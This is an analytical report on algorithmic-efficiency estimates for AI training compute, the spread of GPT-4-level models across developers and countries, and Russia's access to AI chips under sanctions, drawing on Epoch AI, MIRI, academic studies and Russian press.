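Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so the differences in capability should come from compute. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 points. Among the leading models, better methods added 0.30 points a year at constant compute, so a year of progress was worth about as much as a 6-fold increase in compute.

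This is the source of Epoch AI's often-quoted estimate of 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide mainly because the estimates differ between Llama generations, at 5-fold for the original Llama, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Compute seems to have added less capability in Llama 3.1, so the equation attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is different and trust it less, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. The central estimate therefore depends on just 12 models from one company.

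MIRI returned to the simpler method for its estimate of a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall. It used models from 2023 to 2025, taking their training compute from Epoch AI's database and their scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, it drew a line through the models that had reached each score with record-low compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

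The line for a score of 45 accounts for much of the difference. It is based on six models released within seven months, and it appears to show the compute required falling 30,000-fold a year. Without this line, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The line begins with Grok-3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored similarly with far less estimated compute. That gap reflects Grok-3's inefficiency rather than a tenfold improvement discovered that week, although the line remains very steep without Grok-3.

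A reader objected that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. MIRI repeated the analysis without them and found an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold. The missing closed models are harder to correct for. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok-3's level first and may have used less compute, but MIRI had no good estimate of how much it used.

Errors in the data can also make the fall look faster. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, a compute estimate that is much too low will set a false record, while one that is too high usually has no effect. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold before MIRI corrected several database entries.

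The index probably favours recent models. It includes tests of how well a model uses tools to complete a task, and hardly any developer was training models to do that two years earlier. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically for these tests. Still, tool use matters to a state that wants a hacking agent, so an index that emphasises it may be more relevant than an older test.

MIRI checked its result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year. The newer model writes out its reasoning and costs more to run, which could explain part of its advantage. But even the versions without post-training performed very similarly.

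### The average developer and the record holder

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compiled the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This single data set gives almost the whole range of published rates. Their equation separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies and models.

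Between the first and last periods in the data, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the requirement fell by roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate for pre-training.

In the same study, the smallest training run that scored 15%, on a scale where random guessing gives zero, shrank 50-fold among major developers between January 2023 and March 2025, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it shrank almost 8,000-fold, or about 63-fold a year. The same models and test therefore suggest that the compute needed falls 3.5-fold, 6-fold or 63-fold a year, depending on which developers one follows.

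A new developer probably won't match the record. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range get 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. Some of this variation probably comes from specialisation, so a model that does unusually well on MMLU-Pro may be ordinary at other things.

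A score of 15% is also very low. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute. Small developers can now match a weak old model with very little compute, but this is little evidence of how soon they could match a strong one.

### Reproducing a result with distilled data

Distillation saves compute without any improvement in the underlying methods. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. This is a 33-fold saving if only DistilBERT's compute is counted, but training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

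Ho, Denain and colleagues leave distilled models out because they want to measure the capability a developer gets from its own training run. MIRI includes them because existing models will normally help to train later ones. MIRI's approach is right for a state that can train on a stronger model's answers, but an estimate without distilled models is better for a state that has no access to stronger models. No one can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest, since developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation.

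Reasoning models cause a similar problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is a factor of 3.2 a year. If MIRI's median of 16-fold a year included all of that gain, only about 5-fold a year would come from other improvements. This calculation is rough because the gain varies between tests and not every line in MIRI's data spans the introduction of reasoning models. But developers can introduce reasoning models only once, so the next few years may not repeat the rate of 2023 to 2025.

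*The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the total rate at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both intervals include threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three figures that are closer together, all between three- and fourfold a year. Their agreement isn't very reassuring, because one is for pre-training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei and one comes from the price of running models.

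### Why small developers may gain less

Some innovations, like the move from the LSTM to the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a method that reduces the compute needed 16-fold at 1e25 FLOP reduces it 8-fold at 1e24 and only 4-fold at 1e23.

Better advice on how to use compute can also reduce the amount needed for a given capability. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on more parameters, with a smaller increase in training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, but following the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

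Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each kind of innovation reduced the compute needed between 2012 and 2023. For a run of 1.3e22 FLOP, they attribute a 352-fold saving to the move from LSTMs to early transformers and a 3.7-fold saving to the new rule for balancing parameters and text. Innovations that work equally well at every size contribute only a 2.6-fold saving. These savings multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 1e16 FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

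Multiplying the savings from separate innovations can also exaggerate progress. When Gundlach and colleagues did this with their individual experiments, they got a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but making all the changes together reduced it only 7.9-fold. However, they didn't test better data or post-training, and they didn't consider anything newer than 2023.

Their results also imply that measured progress can continue without any new discoveries. If modern transformers are trained with more compute each year, they seem to become 63% more efficient annually compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, even though their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. A state that already uses transformers but can't get more chips would not benefit from that 63% annual gain.

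To measure the effects of data and training recipes separately, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of publicly available recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2025 recipe and data together cut it only about 15-fold compared with those of 2019, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate effects. That is 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate.

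They expect some methods to help more in larger runs, which would make 1.57 too low for a serious national project. But they think careful selection of data may help small models more, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Progress in data could therefore partly offset the advantage that large developers get from new methods. Anyone can also download the text collections used in the experiment.

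How much this matters for a mid-tier state depends on how many chips it has. The 5,000 old A100s mentioned earlier could deliver about 4.5e24 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly 350 times the compute of the run for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold saving. A state with such a cluster would get most of the benefit of the transformer, while a group with a few dozen chips would get much less. But the compute needed for any fixed capability should eventually fall more slowly for everyone, because each saving shrinks the required run and methods of this kind save less in smaller runs.

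### What GPT-4 would take three years later

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of about 2e25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a run three years later needs a twenty-seventh as much, or about 7e23 FLOP. The table shows the compute needed at other rates of decline and how long each run would take on 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. With OpenAI's original methods, the run would take 662 days on that cluster.

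| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Compute after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 5e24 FLOP | 171 days |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2e24 FLOP | 71 days |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 7e23 FLOP | 24 days |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9e22 FLOP | 3 days |
| 8.6-fold | MIRI, at GPT-4's level | 3e22 FLOP | 1 day |
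| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 5e21 FLOP | 4 hours |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 9e19 FLOP | 4 minutes |

The last row is not credible. A run of 9e19 FLOP could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 15 billion tokens, not much more text than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. MIRI measured its average over a few years and many levels of capability, and it can't simply be extended three years from GPT-4.

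GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, so the best figure for it in MIRI's data is the trend for a score of 20. The compute needed to reach that score falls 8.6-fold a year. Even this rate may be too fast. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, one of the record-setting models at a score of 25, ranks above GPT-4 on the index, but it has only 1.2 billion parameters and probably doesn't know as much.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a useful check because its size and the amount of its training data are public. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 3.3e24 FLOP. The final run alone would cost about $5 million at $2 an hour for an H100 and 35% utilisation.

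DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen threefold a year, it would have been 2.9e24 FLOP by then. It would have been 8.7e23 FLOP at sixfold a year and 1.6e23 FLOP at 16-fold. DeepSeek used close to the threefold figure, but V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less compute.

On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and OpenAI's later GPT-4o scores 1.77. If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o, the extra 0.17 points correspond to a 2.75-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek could then have matched GPT-4 with roughly 1.2e24 FLOP, which implies that the compute needed fell about 5-fold a year. A developer aiming only at GPT-4's level might have needed even less.

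Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. This suggests that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year. For a forecast several years ahead, a rate of 3-fold to 10-fold a year therefore seems more reasonable than 60-fold, at least for broad ability. The compute needed for a narrow skill could fall faster, especially with distillation.

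### The slower fall in the price of compute

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year over the past six decades. The figures cited earlier for AI chips, from Pilz and colleagues and from Scharre, are slightly lower, at about 1.4-fold. At these rates, better chips alone would cut the price of a given run by a factor of about 3 over three years. Better methods alone would cut it by a factor of 27 over the same period, even at the older estimate of threefold a year.

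With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the total cost falls 4.2-fold a year if methods and data improve 3-fold, and 8.4-fold if they improve 6-fold. The state with $50 million that wants to match a $1 billion model then waits 2.1 years in the first case and 1.4 years in the second. If methods and data improve at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year, it waits 2.8 years.

Faster progress in methods also shortens the delay caused by a ban on new chips. In the earlier example, losing access to better chips delayed the state by less than nine months. The delay would be about three months if methods improved 6-fold a year, and 15 months if they improved 2.1-fold a year.

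## How quickly GPT-4-level models spread between 2023 and 2025

Estimates of the yearly fall in compute requirements average over many models. Another way to test the theory is to track when different developers reached a single level of capability. GPT-4's level is the best documented. Anthropic matched it after nearly a year, the first open-weight models after 15 to 16 months, and a company outside the United States and China after 16 months.

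These lags come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 tests. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 125.8. Points on this scale are meaningful only in comparison with other scores. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to less than a month of recent progress.

### A year at the top

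GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 with a score of 126.9. That one-point lead is well within the margin of error, so Anthropic took almost a year just to match GPT-4. Google may have matched it slightly earlier with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced in December 2023 and trained with an estimated 5e25 FLOP, but the index has no score for that model.

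No model since GPT-4 has led the index for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead has been about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4 was an outlier at its launch and that competition has since become much fiercer. But all 17 models that led the index between GPT-4 and June 2026 came from American companies, so the shorter leads show that these companies now catch up with each other quickly, not that anyone else does.

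### Open weights and other countries

The table lists some of the models that reached GPT-4's level and two that fell short.

| Date | Model | Developer | Country | Index score | Training compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | United States | 125.8 | 2.1e25 FLOP | closed |
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | 111.4 | 3.8e24 FLOP | open |
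| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral | France | 120.9 | 1.1e25 FLOP | closed |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | United States | 126.9 | 1.6e25 FLOP | closed |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | China | 125.4 | 3.0e24 FLOP | open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | United States | 129.0 | 3.8e25 FLOP | open |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | France | 127.5 | 2.1e25 FLOP | open, non-commercial |
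| December 2024 | Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | 131.0 | 9.3e23 FLOP | open |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Google | United States | 131.1 | 2.3e24 FLOP | open |

Fifteen months after GPT-4's release, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B became the first open-weight model to come within half a point of it. Llama 3.1 405B clearly passed GPT-4 in July 2024. From then on, any government could download a model as good as GPT-4 instead of training one.

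The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 one day after Llama 3.1 405B, so it passed GPT-4 at almost the same time as the open-weight models did. An earlier Mistral model had come within five points of GPT-4 in February 2024, three days before Claude 3 Opus. The earlier model's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 115 to 128.

The open-weight lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used as the threshold. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 121.7, four points below the original. With that score as the threshold, the lag shortens to 13 months, because Meta's Llama 3 70B reached it in April 2024. Claude 3 Opus is still the first rival model to reach it.

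Alibaba matched GPT-4 after 15 months, using a seventh of its training compute. By the waiting rule given earlier, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute waits about 21 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and 13 months if it falls sixfold. Microsoft matched GPT-4 with Phi-4 after 21 months, using less than a twentieth of the compute. That wait is almost exactly what the rule gives for a sixfold annual fall.

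However, Alibaba and Microsoft were among the most efficient followers, and the rule works badly for others. Mistral used about as much compute as OpenAI for Mistral Large 2, and Meta used nearly twice as much as OpenAI. The rule predicts no wait for either company, but both took 16 months. A shortage of compute in the final run can't explain that delay. They may have needed the time to assemble a cluster or to learn what OpenAI already knew, and cheaper compute doesn't by itself speed up either.

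The United Arab Emirates had even less success. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B with more compute than Alibaba later used for Qwen2-72B, yet Falcon-180B scores 14 points lower. Alibaba had nine more months of published research to draw on, but Meta's Llama 2 70B, released two months before Falcon-180B, scores 113.2 and took about a fifth of the compute. The interval for Falcon-180B is wide, from 108 to 124, so it may not be worse than Llama 2. Even the top of that interval is below GPT-4's score.

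### On a single graphics card

A model can run on a home computer only if its parameters fit in the memory of the graphics card. Developers often round each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, which slightly reduces accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters then takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes. Qwen2-72B would need 36 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes on even the newer RTX 5090.

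By this standard, GPT-4-level performance reached a single consumer card with Phi-4 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, so it fits easily, and even the low end of its interval, 127.8, is above GPT-4's score. If Phi-4 is excluded because it may be better at tests than at other work, the date moves to March 2025, when Gemma 3 27B came out, and the lag becomes two years. If the standard is instead the weaker GPT-4 of June 2023, Gemma 2 27B met it in June 2024 with a score of 122.3, 15 months after the original GPT-4 came out. The real date may also be a few months before Phi-4, because the index has no score for Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba released in September 2024.

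That is slower than the usual figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. The original analysis, as copied on Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The analysis uses four separate measures instead of the combined index, and it says the lag in real use may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

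A model's ability to run on a gaming card does more to weaken hardware controls than to help states, since any state can afford a server. A government can try to count large clusters and keep them from a rival, but it can't do the same with a product that shops sell to millions of people. One card can serve only a few users, though, so an operation that needs thousands of copies still requires a data centre.

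### Thirty-three models at GPT-4's scale

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs of at least 1e25 FLOP includes 33 models, but only 25 have a numerical compute estimate. By those estimates, 15 models besides GPT-4 used at least as much training compute as GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP.

Only 12 developers trained all 33 models:

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia | 26 |
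| China | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Huawei | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Three of the 33 generate video instead of text, and Meta was still training another, Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it, so the count could be too low.

Aramco's Metabrain is the model on the list that comes closest to being from a mid-tier state. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP from its parameter count and the amount of training data, and rates the estimate as low-precision. If the estimate is even slightly too high, the model is below the threshold. The index has no score for Metabrain, and compute alone doesn't show how good a model is. Falcon-180B, for example, scored below a model trained with far less compute.

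The compute estimates for several closed models are also partly circular. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, so Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. We therefore can't tell from the list whether Anthropic matched GPT-4 with better methods or with a similar amount of compute.

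For a mid-tier state, the larger problem is that the list leaves out the models that needed the least compute to reach GPT-4's level. Qwen2-72B, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are not on it because they all reached that level with far less than 1e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI doesn't record which models were trained on a stronger model's outputs, so it is hard to say how often developers used distillation. It probably helped with Phi-4, since Microsoft trained the model largely on artificial text and has described GPT-4 as its teacher. A state that copied Microsoft's approach would need a teacher model as well as the 9.3e23 FLOP, but by December 2024 it could have downloaded one.

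### Rich companies with legal access to chips

GPT-4-level models spread quickly, but mostly among companies that could buy or rent whatever compute they needed. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the first Mistral Large from its training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Mistral could buy compute at market prices, which Iran can't. Alibaba faced more restrictions, but until October 2023 Chinese companies could lawfully buy the chips Nvidia made for their market. Neither the list nor the index includes a model from Russia or Iran, so the GPT-4 case gives no direct measure of how quickly a state under sanctions could reach that level.

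Later models in the same index suggest that the gap has closed for people who download models and widened for developers outside the two leading countries. Here are the lags for GPT-4 and two later frontier models:

| Frontier model | First open-weight model at its level | First model from outside the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 15–16 months | 16 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 7 months | none by June 2026 |
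| GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | none by June 2026 |

Alibaba matched o1 with an open-weight version of Qwen3 in July 2025, and Moonshot matched GPT-5 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The best score from outside the United States and China is 135.3, for Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, more than seven points below o1. The index covers few developers outside those two countries and has no score for some of Mistral's later models, so a better model may exist. Still, France had earlier matched the frontier of 16 months before, but a year and a half after o1 came out it had no scored model at o1's level, despite having legal access to chips throughout.

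### Tests that became targets

The lags also depend on how well test scores reflect ability. OpenAI built GPT-4 before most of the index's newer tests existed, while later developers could train with those tests in mind. Epoch AI says this can make the index overestimate some models, and that there is some evidence of it among open-weight ones. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which stops developers from reporting only their best results but doesn't help if a developer has trained the model for the test.

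Microsoft's phi-3-small, released in April 2024 with 7.4 billion parameters, scores 121.4, almost the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but used only 1% of the training compute. Phi-3-small was probably good at what the tests measure and worse at much else, such as the broad knowledge needed to advise on pathogens. If its score did reflect its overall ability, the compute needed to match that version of GPT-4 would have fallen about 60-fold a year.

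If the tests overstate the abilities of small and recent models, GPT-4's full range of abilities took longer to spread than the index suggests. The error is probably smallest for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, which took at least as much compute to train as GPT-4. Their lag of about 16 months therefore seems more reliable than the 21-month lag for models that run on a consumer graphics card.

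### The cost of later frontier models

GPT-4 was cheap by current standards. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. A company that wanted to match the frontier by the same route as Meta, with as much compute as the leader, would have to pay far more today. xAI used an estimated 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, or 24 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. (Not every leading model took such a jump. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6e25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's.)

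So far, though, the most efficient followers have not needed larger training runs. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP, just over a quarter of GPT-4's total. The model came out in January 2026 and scores 148.4, slightly above OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April 2025. Several companies outside the United States and China already had enough chips to train at GPT-4's level, so they could have done Kimi K2.5's final run. None of them has a comparable score, which suggests that experiments, data or skilled researchers are holding them back more than the price of the final run.

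Running the models is a separate expense. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to use, even though the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A state that obtains a reasoning model like o1 has to pay to generate its long intermediate steps as well as its answers.

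## What compute Russia, Iran and similar states have, and the dates it implies

Neither Russia nor Iran appears in the record of GPT-4-level models, so a date for either country has to be estimated from its chips. A March 2026 count of Russia's AI chips suggests that repeating GPT-4's training run would take all of them about four months. Russia's best-documented large model, Sberbank's GigaChat Ultra, used about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, Russia would have enough compute to match xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, at some point between late 2026 and early 2030. Estimates for Iran rest on much weaker evidence.

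### Russia's stock of chips

Russia's commercial data centres use the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and companies run the equivalent of about 8,000 more on their own premises, according to figures from the Russian IT company T1 in CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). At 35% utilisation, 18,000 A100s would deliver about 1.6e25 FLOP in a hundred days. That is three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-4 and 3% of the roughly 5e26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4.

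No developer could use all these chips at once, because they belong to many owners and are already in use for other work. T1 found that only 9% of Russian organisations had all the computing power they needed for AI. But the count may leave out private clusters at Sberbank and Yandex, the country's two main AI developers, and it would probably miss a secret government cluster.

Judging by spending figures, the real stock could be larger. An executive at the server maker Yadro estimated that Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers in 2025, while its competitor Fplus put the market at 30 to 40 billion (CNews, *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов*, 2026). At about 76 roubles to the dollar, that is $400 million to $800 million. If an H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would buy 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, equal to at least 33,000 A100s, so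 a single year's purchases would exceed T1's entire count.

Some of the difference probably comes from high prices. T1 says chips have become more expensive and slower to arrive since Nvidia left Russia. Buyers also spend much of the money on weaker chips. At the cloud provider Reg.oblako, 63% of corporate customers use Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card far less powerful than the H100. Kommersant's *На сложных облаках* (2026) reports that basic cards are plentiful in Russia, but the powerful ones needed to train large models remain scarce.

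The Russian government may control more AI chips than any private company, which matters for a national project. Fplus estimates that the public sector accounted for 50–60% of Russia's AI server market in 2025.

Some years ago a Russian group planned several supercomputers with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Even one of them would equal about 33,000 A100s, almost twice T1's count. If anyone has built such a machine, T1's count does not include it. Electricity would not be the obstacle, since the online retailer Wildberries plans to have 20 megawatts of data centres by 2027, which could power around 14,000 H100s if they ran nothing else.

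### Smuggled, Chinese and domestic chips

Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) takes this figure from the Wall Street Journal and notes that it leaves out some shipments through third countries. Much of the trade now goes that way, so the real fall was probably smaller.

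The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation into Russian data centres, found that server parts from Taiwan, China and South Korea reached Russia through shell companies with no website or phone number. Zuhair's *Russia Is Reportedly Getting Access To NVIDIA’s High-End AI Chips* describes reports that high-end Nvidia chips also arrived through an Indian pharmaceutical company. According to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, even a server that its maker advertises as having a "sovereign architecture" depends entirely on grey-market chips.

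These routes are unreliable. In November 2026, CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* reported a sharp fall in AI servers reaching Russia through parallel imports, which bring in goods without the manufacturer's permission. Smuggled chips are also harder to keep running, because without the manufacturer's support one breakdown can force the owner to replace a whole system. A careful buyer therefore needs spares.

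Russia cannot replace these chips with its own. Its most advanced chipmaking programme aims to reach 65 nanometres by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (2026). Russian companies assemble AI servers, but all with foreign processors. In October 2026, a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones (CNews, *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России*, 2026).

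China is the most promising supplier. During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sberbank's head, German Gref, said the bank hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. Reuters noted that Sberbank would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth.

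A Russian cluster of 10,000 chips would need only 1.3% of this production of 750,000. The Chinese government could probably arrange that. But Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models, and its version for training was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Sberbank would also have to adapt its software. T1 says that companies that switch chip suppliers practically have to rewrite their code, which few can manage. Even so, Russian firms are seriously considering Chinese chips because of what CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) calls a real chip famine.

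A state can also rent chips abroad without importing any. Zuhair lists rental services among the workarounds sanctioned countries use. At $2 an hour each, 1,000 H100s would cost about $5 million for a hundred days and deliver 3e24 FLOP. Ten times as many would cost about $50 million and deliver more compute than was used to train GPT-4. A front company might manage to rent 1,000 chips, but a provider would be more likely to ask who the customer was if the order were for 10,000.

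### GigaChat Ultra's training compute

Sberbank released a preview of GigaChat Ultra in November 2025. CNews' *«Сбер» выложил в открытый доступ линейку передовых российских нейросетевых моделей* (2025) reported that it was the first Russian model of its scale and that training was still under way. The following version, 3.1, has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for each token, according to the GigaChat team. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a product listing, gives 14 trillion training tokens. The usual formula then gives:

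6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0e24 FLOP

The token count is the least reliable part of this estimate, because it comes from a product listing rather than a technical report and Sberbank continued training after the preview. If the true count were 20 trillion, the total would be 4.3e24 FLOP.

About 1,000 H100s, or 3,300 A100s, could do the 3.0e24 FLOP run in a hundred days. The 3,300 A100s would be less than a fifth of T1's count, so Sberbank could plausibly have done the run with chips already in Russia.

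The total is also close to the 3.3e24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3, and the two models have similar numbers of active parameters and training tokens. GigaChat shares two of V3's main design features, compressed memory for long texts and training to predict several tokens at a time. Sberbank says it trained GigaChat from scratch, so it seems to have borrowed DeepSeek's published design rather than V3's parameters.

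About 5.5 trillion tokens of GigaChat's wider training data were synthetic, meaning other models had written or rewritten the text. If Sberbank used stronger foreign models for this, some of GigaChat's ability comes from distillation, and 3.0e24 FLOP understates the compute behind it.

### How far behind Russian models are

In September 2026, Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and a year behind American ones. He blamed the shortage of compute and expected the gap to last (Kommersant, *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, 2026). In October, Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, gave the same figures and blamed access to chips (Фещук, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026).

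Both men speak for the developer of GigaChat, so their agreement adds little evidence. They have an interest in the gap looking small enough to close but large enough to justify more money for chips. Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with Gref that developing AI in Russia was very difficult under present conditions (BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026)).

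Bloomberg is more pessimistic. In September 2026 it judged that Russia was unlikely to be able to build frontier models and was turning to Chinese and Western open-weight models instead, according to Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026). *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state. It attributes this to weak property rights and concentrated power, as well as sanctions and the emigration of specialists. Bloomberg and Gref could both be right, since Russia could stay a year behind the frontier without ever building a frontier model.

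Sberbank's own test results give some support to the claim of six months. They compare GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, from July 2026, with DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025. These are some of the scores that the GigaChat team published:

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
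| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

On average, GigaChat nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that was seven months old. But six of the 15 tests are mainly in Russian, and excluding them widens the gap from 0.9 points to 2.6. GigaChat did worst relative to DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench 2, where it scored less than half as much. That test is the most similar to hacking, which requires an agent to work through many commands without losing track. GigaChat could therefore be six months behind in general ability but further behind in cyber attack. DeepSeek V3.2 was also not the strongest Chinese model available in July 2026.

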